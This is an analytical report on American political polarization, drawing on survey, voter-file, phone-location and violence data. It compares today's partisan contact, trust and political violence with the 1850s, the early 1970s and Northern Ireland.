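Losing a relationship includes being dropped by the other person, which explains some of the difference. Of the people in Güngör and Ditto's research who reported a breakup, 66 percent of Democrats but only 27 percent of Republicans said they had ended it themselves. In the April 2025 survey, 47 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans had been through a breakup. Multiplying these figures suggests that around 31 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans had ended a relationship, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different surveys. The Survey Center on American Life, looking only at friendships, found that 20 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans had ended one.

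The evidence that political breakups happen is stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more common, which Güngör and Ditto call limited. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in one of their surveys, about 14 percent of people had lost a relationship over the 2016 election and 18 percent had lost one over the 2024 election, in roughly half the time. But most of their respondents came from panels that people volunteer to join, which attract people who care about politics. Republicans may also have under-reported breakups, and Democrats may have over-reported them.

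Based on four national experiments, the political scientist Yanna Krupnikov argues that a political disagreement is often the last step in a relationship that was already failing. People were more likely to "unfriend" someone over politics if they had already found that person unpleasant. On this view, some of these relationships would have ended over something else, such as money or a wedding invitation, if politics had not come up first.

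Political differences appear to have done little harm to most families. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people how much these differences had hurt their relationships with family members over the previous four years. *Are American families really being torn apart by politics*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 66 percent answered "not at all" and 18 percent "a little", while fewer than 3 percent said "a great deal". But people who answered after both the 2020 and 2024 elections reported slightly more harm the second time, according to ScienceBlog's *More Than a Third of Americans Have Lost Relationships Over Politics*.

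Güngör and Ditto found that people who had a friendship end over politics felt colder towards the other party's voters than others in their own party did, even after accounting for how strongly people identified with their party. They also thought their opponents were more extreme. Hostile people may be quicker to end friendships, or losing a friend may remove a reason to think well of the other side. Both may be true, and surveys that question each person only once cannot show which matters more.

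### People who keep quiet

In 1954, during the hunt for suspected communists, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked Americans whether they felt "as free to speak your mind as you used to". Only 13 percent said they felt less free. By 2020 the figure was 46 percent, according to *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson 2025). Researchers call this self-censorship, meaning that people withhold their views when nothing formally prevents them from speaking.

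Stouffer's question is a poor way to compare the two periods, because respondents compare themselves with their own past. A communist who had kept quiet since the 1930s could truthfully have said in 1954 that he felt as free as he used to. The rise therefore shows that more Americans feel they have lost some freedom to speak, not that they have less of it than people had in 1954. Gibson also objects that a single yes-or-no question cannot capture how people behave in different company.

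He therefore compares surveys from 1987 and 2022 that asked about five settings, such as family, friends and work. In 1987, 72 percent of people felt free to express their political views in all five, compared with 23.5 percent in 2022. The share who were reluctant in every setting rose from 5.6 to 27.4 percent. The wording of the questions had changed somewhat, and the 2022 figures count anyone who was at all worried, which may exaggerate the difference. Even so, 45 percent in 2022 had some worry about expressing their views to their immediate family.

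The change was far greater among white Americans. In 1987, 12.8 percent of white Americans and 23.1 percent of Black Americans were reluctant to express their views to co-workers. By 2022, 57.3 percent of white Americans and 43.9 percent of Black Americans worried about doing so.

In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, Gibson and Sutherland link the national rise in self-censorship to the rise in affective polarization. But Gibson found in 1987, and both found in 2020, that people who dislike the other party more are not more likely to keep quiet. Gibson infers that self-censorship depends on how hostile the people around you are, rather than on your own hostility. This is plausible, but his surveys did not measure respondents' surroundings, and many other things changed over those decades.

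How much more silenced Republicans seem than Democrats depends on the survey question. Gibson and Sutherland's *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* used Stouffer's question and found that 39 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans felt less free to speak their minds. Ekins (2020), at the libertarian Cato Institute, asked whether the political climate stopped people from saying things that others might find offensive, and 52 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans said yes. Mentioning offence probably makes people think of some opinions more than others.

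Social media cannot have started the trend, because Americans already felt less free to speak by 2005, the year before Facebook opened to the general public. This finding comes from earlier work by Gibson comparing 1954, 1987 and 2005, as summarized by Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate at universities. Social media may still have contributed to the later rise.

In 1971, 83 percent of Germans felt they could freely express their political opinion, but in 2021 only 45 percent did, according to research by Menzner and Traunmüller that Gibson cites. These surveys are further apart than Mutz's, and unlike Stouffer's question, the German one is about the present, so the answers don't depend on how people remember the past. Germany also has several large parties, so hostility between two camps, as in the United States, cannot fully explain the decline. Supporters of the far-right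 party AfD and people with populist attitudes felt less free than others, which may reflect real social pressure on them or a political message that they are being silenced.

### How the findings fit together

The findings on breaking off conversations come mostly from a later period than Mutz's. Her second survey took place in 2020, when the Pew Research Center figure was 42 percent and had not risen since 2019. The jump came after September 2024. The two sources therefore do not conflict over the years they both cover, and her results do not show what has happened since.

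They also cover different periods, since Mutz counts the people someone talks to now, while the questions about withdrawal cover any time in the past. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her uncle in 2017 and they never discuss politics again, but a Republican joins her office the next year and they argue over lunch. Ruth has withdrawn from one conversation but still has one opponent she talks to. If each year one in twenty of the people who had never withdrawn did so, about 40 percent of people would have withdrawn after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and the number of opponents people talk to need not have fallen.

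Mutz believes that most conversation with opponents is unplanned in this way. People don't seek it out, but they can't avoid it because some of their coworkers and relatives disagree with them. Close friendships across party lines have survived too. In a poll covered by the Washington Examiner's *Republicans more likely than Democrats to have close friends in other party*, 77 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats who considered themselves core members of their party had a close friend in the other one.

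People can censor themselves and still keep in steady contact with those who disagree with them. Ruth, for example, may see her uncle as often as ever but say less to him. Gibson points out that people in a community where everyone agreed would have nothing to hold back. Those who worry about speaking their minds presumably know someone who might object. He cites an experiment by Carlson and Settle in which people considered imaginary conversations, and expecting disagreement was the strongest of several reasons for hiding their true beliefs.

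That possibility is the strongest reason not to be reassured by Mutz's results. She asked people whom they talked to and how often, but a respondent could name an opponent with whom every exchange was brief and guarded. If people have become less frank with opponents, they could be deliberating less while talking to them just as often. People could give about as many reasons for opposing views on the issues in 2020 as in 1996, which suggests that they were still hearing some in conversation, though they could have learned them from the news.

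Rising interest in politics could explain much of the rest. Democrats gained the most like-minded partners between 1996 and 2020, and liberal Democrats were the most likely to have broken off a political conversation by 2025. Someone who starts to care more about politics will probably discuss it more with friends who agree and lose patience with those who don't. The extra discussion shows up in Mutz's surveys, and the lost patience in the surveys on withdrawal. If that impatience has grown enough since 2024 to outweigh people's contact with opponents through work and family, a third round of Mutz's survey before the 2028 election should find that people talk politics with fewer opponents.

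## Records of contact, trust and cooperation

Mutz's respondents had to remember whom they talked to and judge how those people voted. Voter files, employment histories and phone locations don't depend on memory, but they show only how close people come to their political opponents, not what they say to each other. By these measures, segregation by party has increased in Americans' neighbourhoods since 2008 but barely changed in their workplaces. The evidence on whether opponents still trust and help each other is less direct and comes from polls, economic games and local officials.

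### Neighbours

*Supplemental Information for The Measurement of Partisan Sorting for 180 Million Voters* describes how the political scientists Jacob Brown and Ryan Enos located the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every registered American voter in 2018. They gave closer neighbours more weight, assuming that people run into them more often. For both the median Democrat and the median Republican, about three in ten encounters would be with a neighbour from the other party, according to Guerin, in *Democrats and Republicans Live Segregated Even within Neighborhoods, Harvard Researchers Find*. A tenth of Democrats would meet virtually no Republicans. Only this most isolated tenth fits the description in Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021), which says the typical Democrat has "almost zero interactions" with Republicans nearby.

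Only about 40 percent of these voters had registered as Democrats or Republicans. Brown and Enos classified many others by the last party primary they had voted in. For just over a third, they estimated the party from race, age, gender, turnout and the local result in 2016. A survey suggested these estimates were right about 77 percent of the time.

Democrats and Republicans had different surroundings even within the same census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Enos told the Harvard Gazette that this seemed like "an almost unnatural level of segregation". But the data counts housemates among a voter's nearest neighbours, and much of the difference disappears when Brown and Enos leave housemates out.

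| Voters compared within the same | Difference in partisan surroundings, all neighbours | Difference without housemates |
|---|---|---|
| State | 26 points | 18 points |
| County | 18 points | 11 points |
| City or town | 13 points | 7 points |
| Census tract | 11 points | 3 points |

Within a tract, most partisan sorting is between households. People tend to share a party with those they live with, but they share one with next-door neighbors only slightly more often than chance would predict.

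Race accounts for part of the national pattern but not all of it. White voters are about as isolated from the other party when Brown and Enos count only their white neighbours as when they count all neighbours. Income, or a preference for large gardens or short commutes, could still be the reason people of one party live near each other.

Partisan segregation between neighbourhoods has also been rising. *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* (Brown, Cantoni and colleagues, 2025) followed 143 million voters in the states that record party registration. Segregation increased from each election to the next between 2008 and 2020, and the share of people living in highly segregated counties rose by 28 percent.

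Few of these voters had moved to get away from opponents. Some counties became more Democratic, mainly because young voters replaced those who died, and others became more Republican, mainly because existing voters changed their registration. Moving for any reason explains only 12 percent of the change in the first group and 14 percent in the second. *Does residential sorting explain geographic polarization* (2018) likewise concludes that moving could not by itself produce anything close to the present level of segregation.

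A street can become more Republican without anyone moving, because residents can switch parties. A Democrat whose neighbour of 20 years becomes a Republican still knows that neighbour and may still lend them a ladder. Segregation figures alone don't show whether people have lost contact with supporters of the other party or whether some of their neighbours have changed their minds.

People may be less segregated by party online than offline. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) compares, county by county, Americans' exposure to each party through their online ties, the places they visit and where they live. It finds more segregation in both physical measures than in online ties.

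### Co-workers

Many people are in closer contact with political opponents at work than in their neighborhood. Frake, Hurst and Kagan (2026), in *Political segregation in the US workplace*, matched voter registrations with the online employment profiles of more than 45 million workers. The average Republican's co-workers were 50 percent Democratic, and the average Democrat's were 32 percent Republican. The two figures differ partly because Democrats make up more of the workforce.

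Democrats' co-workers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than Republicans' co-workers. The gap was 2.9 points among people in the same area, industry and occupation, so about three-quarters of the overall gap reflects where people live and what work they do. Gender segregation, measured in the same way, was 2.8 points.

The smaller figure may understate the role of politics, because politics can influence which occupation people choose. Drill operators and pilots are among the most Republican occupations, and social workers and historians among the most Democratic, according to the Ross School of Business' *Check politics at the door*. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) finds that a co-worker is 10 percent more likely to share a person's party than the local mix of voters would predict. Chinoy and Koenen also followed people as they changed jobs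 and found that workers without a firm political commitment adopt the politics of their workplace.

Workplace segregation between Democrats and Republicans was 11.1 points in 2012 and 11.0 in 2024. Social media became far more important in politics during those years, so if it drove the two groups into separate workplaces, something else must have cancelled the effect. In *Smith's Reuben Hurst and Co-Authors Map Political Fault Lines* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026), Hurst argues that the results can equally be read as evidence of lasting contact between the parties. He adds that colleagues solve problems together under a shared boss, and that older research found that contact reduces prejudice under such conditions.

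These results support Mutz's view that work keeps bringing people into contact with political opponents they didn't choose. But online profiles probably cover office workers better than cleaners or farmhands, and people who share an office may keep their politics to themselves, as Gibson's surveys suggest.

### Spouses and Thanksgiving dinners

In 2018, Eitan Hersh and Yair Ghitza examined voter records for 18 million American households and found that three in ten married couples had mismatched party affiliations. Only about a third of those couples paired a Democrat with a Republican, and in the rest one spouse was an independent. *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties* (Chen and Rohla, 2017) cites earlier research showing that dating and marriage sort people more strongly by politics than by looks or personality. This sorting could arise without people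 rejecting partners over politics, because couples often meet at a church or university where most people vote the same way, and one spouse may convert the other.

Chen and Rohla studied whether politics shortens the time relatives spend together, using location data from more than ten million smartphones in November 2016, just after Donald Trump defeated Hillary Clinton. They treated each phone's location between 1 and 4 a.m. as the user's home and its location on Thanksgiving afternoon as the place where the user had dinner.

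Since phones don't reveal votes, they used the election results in each precinct, the smallest voting area, to estimate the chance that a traveller and a host had voted differently. Suppose Clinton won 75 percent of the two-party vote in the traveller's precinct and 40 percent in the host's. The traveller could have voted for Clinton and the host for Trump, or the other way round:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

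Chen and Rohla then compared travellers who had the same home area and the same destination area. They estimate that dinners between people who voted differently were 30 to 50 minutes shorter, compared with an average of 257 minutes. This estimate compares pairs of precincts where disagreement was certain with pairs where agreement was certain, and few pairs were close to either. The chance of disagreement averaged 44 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A 10-point increase was associated with a dinner only about 4 to 6 minutes shorter.

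Cross-party dinners were also shorter in 2015, before the election, so the campaign may not explain all of the difference. For instance, relatives who live in politically different places may be less close. Chen and Rohla found no sign that travellers had switched to more like-minded hosts between the two years.

Chen and Rohla's best evidence of a political cause comes from television advertising. They compared travellers who lived just on either side of a boundary between television markets, where one side had seen more presidential advertising. For every thousand advertisements in the traveller's home market, cross-party dinners in 2016 were a further 2.6 minutes shorter. The advertisements had no such relation to dinners in 2015, before they aired. This natural experiment links a communication technology, though an old one, to less time with political opponents. Chen and Rohla point out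 that campaigns also hold more rallies where they advertise, which may explain part of the effect.

Researchers using phone data calculated that Americans lost 34 million hours of "cross-partisan discourse" over one Thanksgiving, but the data could not show whether families would have spent those hours talking about politics or something else. The Journalist's Resource describes two later papers. In one, Byungkyu Lee used the same phone data and found that families with strong but differing political views had shorter meals, especially in states where the election was close. In the other, Frimer and Skitka concluded that most Americans manage to put their differences aside and enjoy the dinner.

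Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) measured avoidance more directly in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They offered people a choice between discussing immigration for three minutes with a supporter of the other party and spending time thinking about their own death. They varied the time spent thinking about death to find the point at which each person had no preference. On average, people found three minutes with an opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death. They had to carry out their final choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

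That average may overstate most people's reluctance. In another of the team's experiments, 61 percent of a control group chose three minutes talking with an opponent over three minutes thinking about death. A very reluctant minority could be raising the average, while most people would talk if the alternative were bad enough.

### Trust in strangers

*Generalized trust* is the belief that most people can be trusted, including strangers. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who held this belief fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. The Pew Research Center also found 34 percent in 2023 and 2024. Much of the decline came before social media existed.

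The Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026) reports that 54 percent of adults now say most people can be trusted. This is higher than the General Social Survey's figure, probably because the two surveys word the question differently. Marquette's respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and that most people can't. The General Social Survey offers a milder alternative, that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people", which even a fairly trusting person might choose.

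In the Marquette poll, trust is lower in each younger group, from 77 percent among people born before 1960 to 35 percent among those born in the 2000s. This could be a lasting difference between generations, as the pollsters believe, or people may become more trusting as they get older. Trust among those born in the 2000s rose from 23 percent in 2021 to 35 percent in 2026, which suggests age matters, although many of the 2026 respondents in that group were too young for the poll in 2021. Trust among all adults stayed between 51 and 55 percent over the same period, but 82 percent of Americans believe that trust in one another is shrinking.

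Heavy users of social media are less trusting, but mostly because they are younger. Of people who had used at most one platform in the past week, 59 percent said most people can be trusted, compared with 46 percent of those who had used five or more. There is no consistent pattern within age groups. Among people born in the 2000s, for example, the figure was 34 percent for both the lightest and the heaviest users.

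This is evidence against the idea that using more platforms makes a person distrustful. It is weaker evidence about society as a whole, because the poll counted platforms, not hours of use, and a comparison between users and non-users would miss any effect on people who never use social media. Social media could lower their trust, for instance by changing what newspapers and politicians talk about.

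People trust those they deal with more than they trust strangers. In the same poll, 79 percent of adults trusted their co-workers a great deal or a fair amount, and 72 percent trusted someone they recognized from their neighbourhood, but only 34 percent trusted a stranger who starts a conversation. Much everyday cooperation is between people who know each other, so it can continue even when they are quite suspicious of everyone else.

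### Money games and local government

None of those questions is about political party. To test whether people treat political opponents differently, researchers have used games with real money. In a *dictator game*, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In a *trust game*, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player starts with $10 and sends $4, the second receives $12. If the second returns $6, the first ends up with $12 and the second with $6. Both gain, but only because the first player risked getting nothing back.

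Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood ran both games for their 2015 article *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* and told each player the other's party. People gave more to members of their own party in both games, while the other player's race made little difference. Party differences reduced cooperation, but the games probably exaggerate how much party matters in daily life. The players were strangers who knew only a few facts about each other and would never meet again. Dale, by contrast, knows from years on the school committee whether Ruth does what she promises.

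Carnegie Corporation's *Polarization in America* (2025) presents the third of three surveys by CivicPulse, a nonpartisan research organization, of elected officials in towns, counties and school districts. In September and October 2025, 89 percent of about 1,400 officials said polarization was harming the country "a lot" or "a great deal", but about 31 percent said this of their own community. The local figure was almost exactly the same in August 2024 and January 2025.

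One reason may be that local disputes often divide people differently than national politics does. A council member in Colorado said that people in the city argue over development and density, so allies in national politics can be opponents at a council meeting. Someone who expects to need an opponent's vote next month has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A council member in Maine was glad that local candidates there appear on the ballot without a party label.

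The difference between 89 and 31 percent probably overstates how well local politics works. Officials were partly judging their own performance, and they know the rest of the country mainly through the news, which covers conflict more than routine work such as road repairs. The 31 percent figure rose to 41 percent among officials who represent more than 50,000 people. Some small towns may be calm only because nearly everyone in them votes the same way, and Brown and Enos's maps make this plausible. Carnegie Corporation's report maintains that officials and residents cooperate in politically mixed places too, but it relies on surveys and interviews and does not count the decisions councils reached.

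The cause of the calm is also unclear. Practical work on drains and school buses may keep hostility over national politics out of the discussion, or communities that already got on well may find it easier to stick to practical matters.

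## Comparison with earlier periods of conflict

Surveys and voter files cover only the past few decades, which leaves out the worst conflicts in American history. The United States is fairly peaceful today compared with the 1850s and 1860s, or even the early 1970s. But political violence has been rising, and party affiliation is more closely tied to race, religion and ideology than it was in 1970. Which of these facts matters more depends on what made earlier political conflicts turn violent, and historians disagree about that.

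### Fights in Congress

In May 1856, Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina, beat Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts nearly to death with a cane in the Senate chamber. Two days earlier, Sumner had given a five-hour speech against the pro-slavery forces in Kansas in which he also mocked another senator's speech impediment (Foner 2018, reviewing *The Field of Blood*). According to The Nation, many historians have described the beating as the moment when civil war became inevitable.

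The Yale historian Joanne Freeman thinks it was less exceptional. For her 2018 book *The Field of Blood*, she read congressmen's letters and the diary of Benjamin Brown French, an editor who spent four decades in Washington. She found at least 70 violent incidents involving members of Congress between 1830 and 1860 (some reviewers say at least 80), or two to three a year. Boyer's review of the book lists canings, duels, fistfights, drawn pistols and brawls on the House floor, and in 1838 one congressman killed another.

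Members of Congress before the Civil War sat in the same rooms as their opponents for months at a time. But Southern members used bullying as a tactic, and BookPage notes that the threat of violence was routine enough to affect debate. Voters often re-elected the fighters. A member who expected a beating for attacking slavery had good reason to say less, so the two sides could deliberate badly even though they met every day.

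The number of fights also reflects how violent the country was in general. According to HistoryNet, Americans took violence for granted in everyday life, and congressmen were often armed and sometimes drunk. One fistfight on the House floor today would therefore be a worse sign than one in 1840.

Members of Congress now rarely hit each other, and the danger comes mostly from strangers. *The Return of Political Violence* (Kalmoe, 2026) reports that threats against members rose from about 900 in 2016 to nearly 15,000 in 2025. A New York Times investigation described in Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026) found thousands of violent threats against elected officials between 2024 and August 2026. Kalmoe attributes two-thirds of threats and harassment to personal anger that doesn't fit neatly with party or ideology, and reports that many threats against Republicans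 come from other Republicans.

Threats can still change votes. Senator Mitt Romney said that at least one Republican colleague switched to acquitting Donald Trump in the 2021 impeachment trial after others warned that the colleague's family would be in danger. Nobody counted threatening letters in 1856, so modern counts of threats cannot be compared with figures from that time.

### Political killings and bombs

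The Civil War killed about 750,000 people in a country of 31 million, equivalent to about 8 million people today. The killing continued after the war, when white supremacists fought to take back power in the South. In Colfax, Louisiana, they killed more than 100 Black men after the 1872 election for governor. Kalmoe puts the number of Black Americans lynched between the end of Reconstruction and the Second World War at 4,000.

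Political violence in the early 1970s was much less deadly, but it was frequent. Bryan Burrough's history *Days of Rage* (2015) cites an FBI count of about 2,500 bombings in 18 months of 1971 and 1972, or almost five a day, though some may not have been political. Kalmoe writes that anti-war bombers often meant to avoid killing anyone, and that most Americans rejected the bombings even though many opposed the war.

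The Cato Institute has counted politically motivated killings on American soil from 1975 to 2025. Excluding the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which account for 88 percent of the deaths, attackers killed 430 people, about eight a year. The risk of being killed was 1 in 19.1 million in 2023 to 2025, compared with 1 in 33.1 million over the whole period. (The paper calls these three-year odds, but they match the yearly number of deaths.) The risk was higher still between 2014 and 2019.

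The paper finds no statistically significant increase in the number of fatal attacks. Its best estimate is a rise of about 7 percent every three years, which compounds to nearly three times as many attacks at the end of the period as at the start (1.07¹⁶ ≈ 2.95). Fatal attacks are so rare that chance could produce a rise of that size, and population growth would explain some of it. The count also starts after the turmoil of 1968 to 1974, so it can't be used to compare the present with those years. And a count of deaths gives every victim the same weight, although the paper points out that the murders of John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy set off riots and changed the course of politics.

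Counts that include non-fatal attacks show a clearer recent rise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, maintains the *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026), which covers attacks and disrupted plots. WaterISAC (2026), a security network for water utilities, reports the CSIS totals for 2025. A *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades*, used the same data to count attacks on the government. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes violence driven by personal grievances.

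| Count | What it covers | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Terrorist attacks | 40 attacks, 31 deaths |
| CSIS | Attacks and plots against the US government | 20 |
| ISD | Attacks and plots linked to extremism, online radicalization or grievances | 39 attacks, 35 plots, 50 deaths |

*Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (Byman and McCabe, 2025) used a CSIS dataset of 750 attacks and plots from 1994 to July 2025, or about 24 a year. The 20 attacks and plots against the government were the most since at least 1994. According to CSIS's *The Rising Threat of Anti-Government Domestic Terrorism*, there were nearly three times as many incidents in which partisans targeted officials, candidates or party workers in five recent years as in the previous 25 combined. That is about 15 times the earlier yearly rate, although that rate was very low.

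The small number of incidents makes it risky to say which side is responsible. CSIS attributed ten of the 20 anti-government incidents in 2025 to the far left and eight to the right, so reclassifying a single case could make the two equal. In *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, Jensen and Cooter (2025) criticized an earlier attempt to find a trend in five incidents, and CSIS itself warns that classifying terrorism unavoidably involves judgment calls.

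Much of this violence also has little to do with Democrats and Republicans. One attack in New Orleans, by a man inspired by the Islamic State, caused 14 of the 31 deaths that CSIS counted in 2025. At least four extremist attacks took place in the United States after it began military action against Iran on February 28, 2026. *The Terrorist Threat to the 2026 World Cup* (Byman and McCabe, 2026) connects two from that March, a mass shooting at a bar in Austin and an attack on a synagogue near Detroit, to the conflicts in the Middle East.

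Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, found that targeted incidents rose by at least 34 percent in 2025, according to Just Security. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2026) reported in April that the risk was still growing. The initiative describes this as a return to rising violence after ups and downs since a peak in 2020 and 2021.

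### How far apart the parties vote

Congress has recorded its votes since 1789, so roll calls are the one indicator that covers every period. In the 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the method behind DW-NOMINATE scores. It places legislators on a map so that those who vote alike are close together, as Voteview's *About the project* explains. An invented example with four legislators and three bills shows the idea:

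| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | No | No | No |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For each bill to split a line of these four at a single point, they must be ordered Adams, Baker, Clark, Davis, or the reverse. We can find this order without knowing what the bills were about.

Real votes don't fit this pattern exactly, so the method gives each bill two positions on the map, one for passing it and one for rejecting it, and assumes that legislators usually, but not always, vote for the nearer one. A computer then adjusts all the positions until the recorded votes become as likely as possible. The distance between the parties is the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. According to *The math behind political polarization* (2018), a single line from left to right correctly predicts 83 percent of votes,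 and adding a second dimension raises this only to 85 percent. The exception is the period just before the Civil War, when extra dimensions improve the fit.

The parties have moved apart since the 1970s, mainly because Republicans moved sharply to the right after 1976. Voteview's *An Update on House and Senate Polarization* rejects the idea that conservative southerners simply switched parties, since northern and southern House Republicans moved right together. A more serious objection is that party leaders choose what Congress votes on. If they stop scheduling bills that split their own side, the parties will look further apart even if nobody changes their mind. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022) avoided this problem by using surveys of candidates, which let them compare positions on the same issues from 1996 to 2008. They found that more extreme legislators, almost all of them Republicans,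 had replaced moderates, and that this explained virtually all of the recent growth in polarization.

NOMINATE scores can't show whether Congress is more divided now than in 1856. Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* advises comparing different Congresses only within a stable two-party period, but in the 1850s the Whig party collapsed and the Republicans replaced it. From 1836 to 1844, the House also refused to consider antislavery petitions, so there are few votes on that dispute to analyse.

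The distance between the parties' voting records in Congress is a poor guide to violence. The parties voted much more alike in 1968 than they do today, yet that year brought two major assassinations and riots in many cities.

### Why the 1950s are a poor baseline

In 1950, a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that Democrats and Republicans were too alike. Its report, *Toward a More Responsible Two-Party System*, called for parties that offered voters a clear choice and kept their promises in office. At the time, a Republican from New York could easily be more liberal than a Democrat from Mississippi. The Democratic Party included both northern liberals and southern segregationists, so someone who disliked one group had little reason to dislike the whole party.

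This overlap made deals between the parties easier, but it depended partly on keeping people out of politics. Southern states prevented most of their Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and southern Democrats used their power in Congress to block or weaken civil rights bills. If Black southerners had been able to vote freely, the parties could hardly have left segregation alone. The hunt for communists also restricted free discussion in the 1950s.

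A comparison that starts in 1955 therefore exaggerates how unusual the present is. Some of the increase in conflict since then happened because people who had been shut out could now press their claims. The survey and segregation studies that begin in 1996 or 2008 don't have this problem, but they can't show whether those years were normal.

### Newspapers, churches and marriages

Most American newspapers in the 1850s openly supported a party, and many depended on party money or government printing contracts. By 1968, most Americans got their news from three television networks and from city papers that claimed to be neutral, though partisan outlets have since returned. The party press was therefore part of the crisis of the 1850s but not that of 1968, which leaves open whether it helped cause the earlier one.

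There is less evidence of contact between the two sides. Northerners and southerners mostly lived far apart, so churches were among the few organizations that ordinary people from both regions belonged to. The Methodists split over slavery in 1844 and the Baptists in 1845. In the 1960s, by contrast, the main disputes divided people within both parties and within many families. Parents and children who argued about Vietnam often did so face to face.

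Party has since become more of a social boundary. Around 1960, roughly one in twenty Americans told pollsters they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. By 2010, about a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would be unhappy. The wording of the question changed, which may explain part of the difference but seems unlikely to explain most of it.

### How earlier conflicts ended

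In Northern Ireland, a violent conflict ended without the two sides mixing much. From the late 1960s to 1998, about 3,500 people died in a conflict among British security forces, mainly Catholic republicans who wanted a united Ireland, and mainly Protestant loyalists who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The population was about 1.5 million, so the same share of the US population today would be nearly 800,000 people. Most Catholic and Protestant children went to separate schools, and many working-class districts of Belfast were almost entirely Catholic or almost entirely Protestant.

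The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 required unionists and nationalists to share power and left the question of Irish unity to a future vote. In a referendum, 71 percent of Northern Ireland's voters approved it. Party leaders had to talk to each other, sometimes in secret, to reach the agreement, but most of their supporters did not have to become friends first. Most schools are still largely divided between Catholics and Protestants, and walls still separate some neighbourhoods. Scholars disagree about whether the armed groups stopped because they realized they couldn't win or because politicians offered them a way into government.

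The American conflicts ended differently. The Civil War stopped when the Confederate armies surrendered. White supremacists in the South kept fighting until they regained control of the state governments, and federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877. Relations between white northerners and southerners then improved, largely at the expense of Black citizens, whom white mobs continued to lynch for decades. This easing of conflict between the regions was a defeat for democracy.

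The violence of the early 1970s faded after the United States ended the draft and withdrew its troops from Vietnam in 1973. The bombers had also lacked public support from the start. Historians still argue about how much the protests shortened the war and how much police action weakened the violent groups.

Historians have long disputed whether better politics could have prevented the Civil War. In the 1930s and 1940s, some blamed a "blundering generation" of politicians and agitators who turned a manageable disagreement into a war. Most historians today see slavery as the central cause and doubt that calmer discussion could have reconciled people who wanted to expand it with people who wanted to end it. If they are right, the breakdown of political conversation in the 1850s was more a result of the conflict over slavery than a cause of the war.

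### What a handful of cases can show

Three or four conflicts are too few to separate the possible causes. The 1850s had a party press, a regional split over slavery, and widespread everyday violence, and no statistical method can show which of these mattered most. Opinion polls based on scientific samples began only in the 1930s, so nobody knows how much ordinary Whigs and Democrats disliked each other. Newspapers and letters mostly record the views of people who cared enough to write.

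Even modern polls on violence are hard to interpret. *The Rise of Political Violence in the United States* reports that in surveys from 2020 and 2021, a majority of Republicans agreed that they "may have to use force" to save the traditional American way of life. Kalmoe writes that general support for political violence has risen substantially in the past decade. But the Cato Institute's paper describes interviews by the political scientist Ryan Kennedy in which many apparent supporters were thinking of court orders or resistance to a dictator.

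Memory is selective too. History News Network's *Acts of incivility in antebellum Congress unveiled in Yale historian's book* reports that Freeman knew of only a handful of fights in Congress when she began her research, and the official record left many out. People who remember only the caning of Sumner will imagine that Congress was otherwise polite. They may also remember the quarrels that led to war and forget similar ones that did not. This weakens Kalmoe's argument that today's trends strongly resemble the beginnings of the worst eras, since how alarming that resemblance is depends on how many peaceful periods began in the same way. LaFrance adds in *American Fury* that the turning points could have gone differently, for instance if the man who tried to shoot Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1933 had hit him.

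Still, there is strong evidence that conflict today is milder than in earlier periods. Kalmoe, an outspoken critic of Trump who expects worse to come, agrees that current violence is far below earlier peaks. Levin's *We Are Not Living Through the 1850s* suggests that the Civil War has too large a place in the popular imagination, because commentators bring it up after almost every political attack.

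The comparison looks more worrying when it considers how people's loyalties line up. The political scientist Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that party, race, religion and ideology now coincide much more than they used to, so each dispute tends to set the same people against each other. In 1968, by contrast, a Democrat who opposed the Vietnam War had Republican allies and opponents within her own party. In this respect the present is closer to 1856 than to 1968. Kalmoe finds that earlier violence had the greatest political impact when racial and other group conflicts overlapped with party and economic interests.

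Geography makes a war between regions much harder to organize today than in the 1850s. The slave states could leave the Union together because they had their own governments and militias, while supporters of today's parties live in the same states and often share a workplace. But smaller-scale violence doesn't need separate territory. In his earlier book on the Civil War, Kalmoe concluded that hatred between parties is most dangerous when leaders plan violence and give their followers specific targets. He sees the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 as an example, because Trump and his allies had told supporters where to gather and when.

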